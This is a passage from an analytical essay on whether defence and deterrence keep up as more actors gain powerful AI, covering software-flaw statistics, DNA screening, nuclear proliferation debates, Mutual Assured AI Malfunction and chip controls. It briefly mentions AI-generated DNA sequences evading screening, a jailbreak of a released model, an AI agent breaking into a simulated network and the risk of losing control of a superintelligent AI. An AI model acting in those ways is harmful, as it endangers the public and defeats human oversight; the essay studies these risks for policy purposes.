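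Defence is much more likely to keep up with the number of attackers when it removes a weakness than when it has to stop each attack separately. Repairing a flaw in a program stops any number of attackers from exploiting it, whereas an interceptor can be used only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so the pattern they found in software may not hold for disease.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

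Whether having many defenders helps depends on how their efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three rules for goods that a whole community shares. Protection can depend on the best single effort, the sum of everyone's efforts or the weakest effort.

A vaccine is close to a best-effort defence, because one laboratory's success can protect everybody. Finding flaws in shared software depends on total effort, since every flaw found and fixed makes all users safer. Screening orders for synthetic DNA depends on the weakest effort if a customer turned away by one company can order from another that doesn't check.

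Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security. He assumed that making an effort is harder for some people than for others. A large group probably includes somebody who finds it easy, so a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable as the group grows. The group probably also includes somebody who finds it very hard, so a system that depends on the weakest effort becomes less reliable.

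In the weakest-effort case, adding defenders makes the defence worse, because the many-holders formula applies to the defenders. If each company has a 99 per cent chance of screening its orders properly, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent for 10 companies, 37 per cent for 100 and less than 1 per cent for 500.

The problem with best-effort and total-effort defences is instead that people leave the work to others. In Varian's model of total effort, the person who gains most relative to the cost does all the work. Hirshleifer found that communities underprovide best-effort goods even more than ordinary public goods. The shortfall is smaller for weakest-effort goods, because anyone who slacks also lowers their own protection.

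Real defences usually mix these rules. Designing a vaccine takes one good laboratory, but vaccinating billions of people takes the combined work of nearly every health service. In software, one researcher can find a flaw on everyone's behalf, but each organisation has to install the fix itself, and an attacker can look for those that haven't.

### Has the balance changed before?

Some optimists argue from history that new technology rarely gives attackers a lasting advantage. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year shows no clear long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. One possible reason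 is that most attackers also have something to defend. A state that invents a better weapon soon needs protection from other states' copies of it, and hackers have to secure their own computers.

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, though. Strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as machine guns and barbed wire did in the First World War, and governments tend to avoid wars they expect to lose. The balance has clearly shifted in particular kinds of fighting, for example when cannon made castles much less useful. Attackers also don't need a lasting advantage, since they could cause a catastrophe during a few bad years. And the idea that attackers also have something to defend doesn't apply to a person who wants to die or to end civilisation.

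Defences kept up if total harm stayed the same while the number of attackers grew. If only the share of attacks that get through stayed the same, a thousandfold rise in attackers still means a thousand times as many successes, so a stable balance in this sense supports the many-holders argument.

Computer crime is a fairly good example of defences keeping up. The number of people able to attack a computer on another continent has grown enormously since the 1980s, and the losses, though large, haven't crippled the online economy. We can learn much less from the record of biological attacks, because so few people have been able to carry out a serious one.

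### The case for building defences first

In the past, societies mostly developed defences after they had been harmed. People lived with smog for years before they dealt with it, and a society can't count on having that long to respond to an engineered pandemic.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants society to build defences in advance by speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that help attackers. He calls this *d/acc* (2025) in an essay of that name, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He also favours technologies that don't concentrate power, and rejects centralised control because the people in charge can themselves be the danger. He doubts that slowing technology down can work for ever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

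He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. The public can buy pocket devices that test the air for the virus, and the makers update them within a day of scientists sequencing it. Buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, which brings the reproduction number, R, below 1. The outbreak disappears within two months.

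A defence like this doesn't have to stop a larger share of attacks as N grows, because it limits the damage from each one. At an R of 0.5, a thousand releases that each infect one person lead to about 2,000 cases. Attackers could succeed every day without approaching Bostrom's threshold. Keeping R below 1 for every plausible pathogen would be extremely difficult, but it is more achievable than stopping 99.9999 per cent of attempts.

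Buterin found AI safety researchers' criticism of his earlier writing particularly compelling. They told him that his plan would suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but that AI might match people within three years and far surpass them within another three. In response, he proposed legal liability for harm, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he would support creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. So Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, doesn't think such technology would be enough if AI advances that quickly.

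Other critics reject what they call "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing more defensive technology is enough to make the world safe. They argue that there is no single offense-defense balance, because a technology's effect depends on who the adversaries are. Suppose a government has a contagious weapon but doesn't use it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. If its neighbour seals that border, the neighbour is safer from invasion, but the government has less reason not to release the disease. A vaccine that the government keeps for its own people would also weaken that restraint.

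This is a serious problem in conflicts between states. It matters less for lone terrorists, since society is always the defender against them and few would have a population to protect. Another part of the same criticism applies to every kind of holder. Progress in one field can't make up for weakness in another, as excellent computer security won't stop a biological virus. An attacker who only wants to do harm can therefore pick the field with the weakest defences.

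In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) also conclude that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They expect attack to be easier in many cases, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Lohn, who studied only cyber conflict, identified 44 ways AI might affect it and concluded that no single answer covers them all.

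### Software flaws in 2025 and 2026

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. Researchers published 48,196 flaws in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*. By mid-November 2026, that year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 flaws on average before June. The October update covered 1,415, one of which attackers had already exploited (Hinton, 2026, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

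The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number published. Hinton reports that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent. The exploited share therefore fell by about a third, but it would have had to fall by about half to keep the number of exploited flaws constant. CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1 per cent. Even with a share that low, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles and the share stays the same.

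The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is not the same as q, the share of attacks that get through. Most of the new flaws come from researchers using AI to search old code, and attackers might never have found many of them. Publishing such flaws can lower the exploited share without stopping any attacks.

The number of exploited flaws is a better guide, and Google's count of them is also rising. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google's analysts counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Neither list measures damage, since an attacker may use a flaw against one company or a million.

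Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. However, the proportion of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 29 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent in the first half of 2026. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to work out from a repair what the flaw was, then attacking anyone who hasn't installed it. A published repair can therefore make people who are slow to install it less safe.

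Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings by the middle of 2026. Only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited one. In the Garfinkel and Dafoe model, a finding counts towards D only when somebody has fixed the flaw, and these figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed.

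The catalogue may lag behind the repairs, because maintainers often fix a flaw before they disclose it. Microsoft's October update shows that a rich company that controls its own code can fix huge numbers of flaws. Any shortage of repairs is likely to be worst for free software that a few volunteers maintain, including some that large companies depend on.

For now, defenders seem to be ahead in finding flaws. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Cisco's analysts expect the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. In the model, more searching would start to favour the defender at that point, provided that people install the repairs.

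### Detection, screening and vaccines

Biological attacks are too rare to provide comparable statistics. Covid-19 is the best guide to how fast defences work. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019, and the Wuhan authorities announced the outbreak on 31 December. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine almost eleven months later, on 2 December, and fully vaccinating half of the world's people took about another year.

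Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, so AI could do little to speed up the design of a similar vaccine. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took the rest of the time. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If an outbreak doubled every week, ten cases would become about 200,000 in that time. Even a vaccine that met the goal would arrive too late unless something else slowed the spread.

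Earlier detection would help a great deal. If cases double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner means facing an eighth as many cases. Health agencies already test wastewater for known diseases. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for, but sequencing costs more and is done in far fewer places.

**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare their orders with known dangerous sequences. Screening developed as a voluntary practice, and not every supplier does it. AI may also weaken the checks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that current models can create sequences that evade screening software. Comparing orders with known sequences is also less useful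 against new designs, and the article reports that in August a team at Stanford described using AI to design a virus not found in nature.

Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey in which 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons or would do so within two to three years. The survey measured opinion and doesn't show how far defences have fallen behind.

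### Why computers and biology may differ

A software company can send a repair to a billion computers overnight at almost no cost per copy, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person. Defenders can rewrite a faulty program, but they can't redesign the human body, so they have to keep pathogens away from it or train its immune system.

People who defend computer networks get far more practice than people who defend against biological attacks. Networks are attacked every day, so a defence that doesn't work usually fails early and on a small scale. The first real test of a biological defence may be a catastrophic attack. Biological defenders can learn from natural outbreaks and exercises, but neither involves an opponent trying to get round the defences.

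These differences suggest that defence is more likely to keep up with N in software than in biology, at least where somebody is responsible for the code. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment are closer to the biological case, because they may have to replace machines or interrupt services to make repairs.

Both fields also have defences that limit the damage from a successful attack. Lohn points out that organisations can keep secure backups and manual controls, and leave the most dangerous systems off the internet. Maersk's staff could switch to manual work after NotPetya, but companies that replace such workers with AI may lose that protection. Clean indoor air and good masks can slow many airborne pathogens before anyone has identified them. They would do much less against a disease that spreads through food or water, or against mirror bacteria growing in soil.

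## Whether deterrence keeps up with the number of holders

A threat of retaliation can prevent an attack that no defence could stop. No country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether this would last if many more states had nuclear weapons, and some think that more holders would make nuclear war less likely. If they are right, and the same is true of AI, the many-holders argument could fail even without better defences, because p would fall as N rose.

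### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, made the classic case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that governments start conventional wars because they hope to win and expect to survive if they lose. A government that attacks a nuclear-armed state could lose its cities even while its armies are winning, so even a small chance of retaliation is enough to stop it, and a small arsenal can deter an attack. Waltz asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

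An attacker also has to think about states it hasn't attacked. Waltz pointed out that even a government that used nuclear weapons against an unarmed neighbour couldn't know how the other nuclear powers would respond. p might fall as N rises mainly because each new nuclear state is one more that might retaliate.

Waltz thought deterrence would restrain even the rulers people feared most. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped provoking Britain once it looked as if British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya also became cautious when his own rule was at risk. In his view, deterrence doesn't require rulers to be rational, only unwilling to run catastrophic risks.

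Waltz favoured a slow spread of nuclear weapons because states would have time to learn to live with them, and he warned that a rapid spread might be destabilising. Seven states had acquired the weapons in 35 years, and he imagined that there might someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. He accepted that a weak state might use its weapons one day, but thought "the world will not end" if it did.

### Sagan's reply

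Waltz assumed that states would look after their weapons carefully because it was in their interest. Sagan (2003), in *More Will Be Worse*, replied that this job falls to large military organisations, whose routines, rivalries and career interests can lead them to do things that no sensible government would choose.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, took his evidence mainly from the United States, which he considered a hard test because its forces were professional and under firm civilian control. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because its test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch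 them on their own, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from their superiors. On 28 October, the air defence command received a false warning that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had inserted a training tape by mistake.

Safety measures sometimes created new dangers. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had happened if the radar went silent. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the explosion would have looked like an attack. A bomber on this mission crashed near the base in 1968, but there was no nuclear explosion.

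Sagan expected newer nuclear states to have more accidents than the superpowers. The newer states have less money for safety devices, they often build their weapons in secret, and many share a border with their main enemy, which leaves them only minutes to check a warning. Their leaders may also let junior commanders decide when to fire. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. During the war, American bombs set off such a large explosion at an ammunition store near Basra that the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington about it. An officer who saw a similar explosion near Baghdad might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

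A state that prepares to retaliate may be less likely to be attacked but more likely to start a war by mistake. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that forces on high alert are thought to deter attacks better but are also more likely to launch by accident.

No accident since Sagan wrote has caused a nuclear explosion. The closest thing to a test came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the kind of accident Sagan would have expected. Pakistan held its fire, as Waltz would have expected.

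### Counting unequal pairs

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) made another version of the optimists' case by comparing pairs of states. In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, they assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may turn nuclear, while a conflict between two nuclear states probably won't, because both fear retaliation. The only use of nuclear weapons in war, by the United States against Japan, fits this assumption.

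Suppose n of ten states have nuclear weapons. Each of the n can be paired with 10 − n unarmed states, so there are n(10 − n) unequal pairs. This number rises to 25 when five states have the weapons, then falls to zero when all ten do. The last column of the table shows the results if a conflict between two nuclear states is half as likely to turn nuclear as one between unequal states, instead of never turning nuclear.

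| Nuclear states | Unequal pairs | Pairs with two nuclear states | Relative risk if these are half as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 8 | 16 | 28 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |

The benefit of arming every state depends heavily on how well deterrence works between nuclear states. If a pair of nuclear states is more than a fifth as dangerous as a pair in which only one has nuclear weapons, a world of ten states is more dangerous when all ten have them than when only one does.

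Using only ten states also makes the peak seem closer than it is. The world has about 200 states, and nine have nuclear weapons, which makes 1,719 unequal pairs, in which only one state has the weapons. A tenth nuclear state would add 181 more. The number would keep rising until 100 states had the weapons, and it wouldn't fall back to 1,719 until 191 did. Even if the assumption is right, further spread would make the world much more dangerous before it made it safer.

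Most of these pairs have no quarrel, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Riker considered selective proliferation. According to Sagan, they favoured it where unarmed states face nuclear-armed enemies. Arming such a state could remove the most dangerous unequal pair in a region, but it would also create unequal pairs between that state and its unarmed neighbours.

In Bostrom's easy-nukes world, the holders are individuals instead of states, and no pair of them is unequal. Everyone can make a bomb, so everyone could in principle retaliate, but cities are still destroyed because some people don't care about retaliation.

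### How far each state's probability must fall

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito analyzed the problem mathematically in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In a model of this kind, an extra nuclear state adds one more government that could start a war, but it may also make the others more cautious.

In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) later warned against drawing conclusions from the direction of the second effect alone, because a model can show whether the total rises or falls only if it predicts how much each state's probability changes. They thought most models in economics and political science couldn't do this, and advised caution about the whole formal debate.

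For example, suppose two nuclear states each have a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, for a total of about 2 per cent. With ten states, the total is lower only if each state's chance falls more than fivefold, to below 0.2 per cent. If it falls to 0.3 per cent, every state has become much more careful, but the total has risen to about 3 per cent. So even if new holders make everyone more careful, the total risk could rise or fall.

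Brito and Intriligator also thought that accidents and other inadvertent behaviour were likely to matter most. The next table shows why this could be true even if deterrence works extremely well. It assumes that each state's chance of deliberately starting a war is 1 per cent a year when there are two nuclear states, and falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of nuclear states. Each state's chance of starting one by accident stays at 0.1 per cent a year.

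| Nuclear states | Deliberate wars expected per century | Accidental wars expected per century | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 5 | 5.1 |

At first the total falls, as Waltz would predict. Beyond about six states it rises again, because few deliberate wars are left to prevent and each new state still adds its own accidents. The inputs are invented, so the figure of six doesn't apply to the real world, but there will be a turning point whenever accidents per state don't fall as the number of states grows.

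### What the record since 1945 can show

At least two states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and none has used one in war in that time. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a yearly risk of nuclear war of up to about 4 per cent. The chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war would have been 46 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The record favours the lower figure, but only by a factor of two.

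It is even harder to tell whether the risk rose or fell as more states acquired the weapons. There were between two and four nuclear states for the first 15 of these years, and at least five for the other 62. There were no wars in either period, so the upper limit on the yearly risk is 20 per cent for the first and about 5 per cent for the second. The risk could have doubled or halved from the first period to the second without changing the number of wars.

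Near misses provide more data, but historians disagree about how close they came to war. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become a nuclear war, and declined to estimate a probability from them. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov refused to allow its launch, and in others the crew never came close to firing it. The chance of at least one war from the 60 incidents was 45 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, and 0.6 per cent if each had a one in 10,000 chance.

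Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered crises, false alarms and the escalation of conventional wars, and put the expected probability of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or a little over 1 per cent a year if the rate was constant. The absence of a nuclear war in that period is compatible with this estimate, but also with much lower ones.

Nuclear weapons may not fully explain the peace. Some scholars call the absence of direct war between great powers since 1945 the "nuclear peace" (Schram 2025, *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*). But Waltz himself attributed it both to nuclear weapons and to there being only two superpowers, each of which knew exactly whom to watch. To the extent that having only two superpowers mattered, the Cold War is a poor guide to a world with many holders. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*,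 raised a similar doubt about applying theories of deterrence to several regional nuclear rivalries at once. The theory that nuclear weapons make states secure and therefore less competitive has also lost support. Avey (2023) reviewed four books published since 2020 that challenge it, largely because nuclear-armed states have kept competing.

Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, doubted that the record alone would settle the argument unless there were perhaps several nuclear wars. He added that the better theory may not lead to the better policy. If Waltz's theory correctly predicted the behaviour of 19 new nuclear states and the twentieth started a nuclear war, the theory would be very successful by the standards of social science, but acting on it would have been a disaster.

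### Who has reason to fear retaliation

Deterrence works against a holder of powerful AI only if somebody can identify the attacker, the attacker has something to lose, and enough of the victim's forces or institutions survive to punish the attack. A potential attacker is likely to hold back if the chance of punishment, multiplied by what the attacker would lose, is greater than the expected gain.

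| Holder | Can others identify it? | What could it lose? | Can anyone punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | Usually, but perhaps after months | Cities, trade and its rulers' power | Yes, if the victim's forces survive |
| Company or laboratory | Usually | Money, reputation and its managers' freedom | Yes, through the courts |
| Political armed group | Often, and it may claim responsibility | Territory, leaders and supporters | Yes, but its members may be hard to find |
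| Apocalyptic cult | Perhaps | Little that it values | Yes, but it may not care |
| Individual | Perhaps after years | Anything from a good career to nothing | Yes, if the person is still alive |

States come closest to meeting all three conditions. Even so, Britain and the United States took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. AI could also weaken a victim's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that it might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, which nuclear states rely on to retaliate after a first strike. Fear that a contagious weapon would spread back to its own people can deter a state even if nobody would identify it as the attacker.

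Deterrence is much less reliable against individuals. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters, and Kaczynski sent bombs for 17 years. Faster investigations would deter someone with a career and a family, but not someone who expects to die in the attack.

Adding holders can also make an attacker harder to identify. Waltz argued that no state could count on staying anonymous after a nuclear attack, which is plausible when there are only a few suspects. Suppose investigators can rule out 99 per cent of innocent holders. With ten holders, probably only the culprit will remain, but with 10,000, about 100 suspects will. If all 10,000 run the same open-weight model, traces of that model won't narrow the list. A new user of such a model therefore mostly adds another suspect, without adding much of the threat of retaliation that a new nuclear state would.

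AI also fails to meet Waltz's condition that the spread be slow. The number of nuclear states grew from one to nine over about six decades, but thousands of organisations can acquire a model in the week its developer publishes the weights.

Threats of punishment do little to prevent accidents, since nobody chooses to have one. They can lead a company to take more precautions, but they can also make its staff keep quiet about near misses. Sagan found that operators of nuclear weapons had strong incentives not to report safety incidents, because their superiors tended to blame them.

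### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence specific to AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds.

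The rivals would have two reasons to act. If the leading state lost control of a superintelligent AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the leading state to hold back on its own. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than let a rival win. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

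The proposed responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage of training runs, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. After that, states would turn to physical attacks, and then to threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect itself. Building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction.

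They claim that this situation already exists, but that states should work to keep it stable by agreeing on what each rung of the ladder means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

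Nuclear deterrence threatens states that use their weapons, whereas MAIM threatens states that try to build the most dangerous AI systems. MAIM would therefore work mainly by keeping N low for those systems, and would do little to make existing holders more careful.

That makes MAIM a policy of preventive attack, which both Waltz and Sagan treated as a failure of deterrence. Waltz thought such attacks achieved little, and that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons and more secretive about it. An AI developer might respond similarly, by keeping copies of its work in several places and hiding its next project. If the developer were in a nuclear-armed state, a physical attack could also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

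Rivals also have difficulty knowing when to act. A missile launch is a distinct event, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. A rival may sabotage a harmless project, or wait until it can no longer stop a dangerous one. Having more rivals makes sabotage of a harmless project more likely, because any one of them can decide to attack, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

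Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so a developer might not be able to tell an attack from a bug. They also want every state to know that its rivals are ready to attack. But a developer that blames a failure on its own software learns nothing about its rivals' resolve and will probably try again. To deter anyone, a saboteur would have to reveal at least part of what it had done, which would make retaliation more likely.

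Sabotage is also practical only while there are few targets. A state can watch a handful of enormous data centres, but as the cost of matching a given capability falls, a growing number of smaller data centres will be able to do the same work. Once someone has published a model's weights, attacking the data centre that trained it won't stop others from using the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect MAIM to work against terrorists or "rogue" regimes. They write that it requires destabilising capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors", and that agreed steps of escalation would have little value if extremists acquired large numbers of AI chips. They therefore pair MAIM with a policy of keeping these chips, the weights of the most capable models and dangerous kinds of help away from terrorists and such regimes. Without that policy, even very effective deterrence would leave a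 risk that grows with the number of holders.

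## Limiting access, preparing for spread, and what each costs

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, which would limit N, the number of holders. Other responses are meant to make attacks less likely to happen, less likely to succeed or less damaging as N grows.

| Response | What it lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips | The number of actors able to train a frontier model | Lost sales, and delays for legitimate buyers |
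| Weight security, staged release and restricted access | The number able to use a model without supervision | More power for whoever decides who gets access |
| Preparing for spread | The share of attacks that succeed, and the damage they do | Money and work from thousands of organisations |
| Universal monitoring | The chance that a willing holder gets as far as an attack | Privacy, and a ready-made tool for a dictator |
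| Stronger global governance | The number of places where holders can escape the rules | Nowhere to go if the government turns bad |

### Keeping the number of holders down

Nuclear weapons have a physical bottleneck, because making fissile material takes large plants that inspectors can look for. Even so, stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and the finished model is a file.

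Specialised chips are the nearest equivalent. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought in a rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) summarises. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, since these companies could otherwise rent chips they can't buy. Sellers also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear buyers will pass the chips on.

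Controls like these can limit who trains frontier models but not who runs them. Toner calls them useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Suppose exporters sell a million chips a year and 1 per cent are diverted. Those 10,000 chips are far too few for a frontier cluster, but they would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each able to run the smallest version of Ergo.

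Weight security protects models that developers have chosen not to publish. If each of five developers had a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be nearly 10 per cent. Better security can greatly lower that figure, but it can't limit access to weights that a developer publishes.

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few trusted users, or offer it only through a monitored service. Anthropic did both with Mythos in 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the company first gave the model only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies so they could repair their own software. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, which routed risky questions to an older model. Three days later Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak,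 a way round the safeguards. The government put both models under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models because the order was too complicated to comply with.

By September, an open-weight model had reportedly caught up with Mythos at building exploits, so defenders had about five months before anybody could use that capability without supervision. That is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

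### The case against extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which they identify by three features. The government acts on harm it expects rather than harm that has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process, for example by declaring an emergency. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

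They argue that a serious attempt to stop AI from spreading would lead to all three. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so the government would have to restrict their release, then access to capable models through companies' services, and eventually what researchers may publish. Each new technology with dangerous uses would prompt demands for more restrictions. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

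Encryption is the best historical example for the case against restricting access. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. The episode shows how much a mistaken restriction can hold back. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody feared that one criminal could use encryption to kill a billion people. It is sensible to wait for proof of harm before restricting a technology when the first disaster will be small enough to learn from.

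They also point to automated tools that search software for flaws. These tools have been far better than people at this for years, and although anyone could download them, they helped defenders more than attackers. This is encouraging, but the tools mostly just find flaws, while an AI agent can also exploit them, as Kimi K3 did when it broke into a simulated company network.

Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some limits. They consider chip controls a modest measure, and they think testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time. Supporters of interim limits also want to gain time. Bostrom notes that when a dangerous technology is new, often only people with particular training and equipment can use it. Screening those people could noticeably lower the risk for a few years, while others prepare more lasting measures.

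People disagree more sharply about what happens if governments do nothing early on. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online post by someone who works on limiting the spread of AI, argues that the more spread a government allows at first, the more invasive and less effective its later enforcement will be. This is true if the government will eventually have to enforce a ban, but there would be less to enforce if society could adapt to the capability instead. The argument therefore depends on whether a defence is possible.

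Restrictions can also crowd out preparation. The Stimson Center reports that the US government tightened access to Mythos and, in the same year, proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps protect American computer networks. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a plausible explanation for such choices. A president can restrict a few companies with an order, but preparing a country for attacks takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at. The two admit that this difficulty is a weakness of their own proposal.

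### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner wants society to treat the adaptation buffer as a deadline for preparing defenses. While the buffer lasts, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use that time to train the staff of power and water companies, build the newest models into security software, stockpile protective equipment and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

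She supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, which delays when a capability becomes widely available. Researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025 she thought forecasts of AI that helps novices make known pathogens were already clear enough that work on defences should begin.

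Toner's proposal covers when to prepare, and Bernardi and colleagues describe what preparation can involve. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures that modify the capability act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the last three. The table uses their example of an attack on critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

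| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous uses | International agreements to bring attackers to justice, better detection of intruders |
| Defence | The harm that a dangerous use causes at first | AI tools for cyber defence, networks for sharing information |
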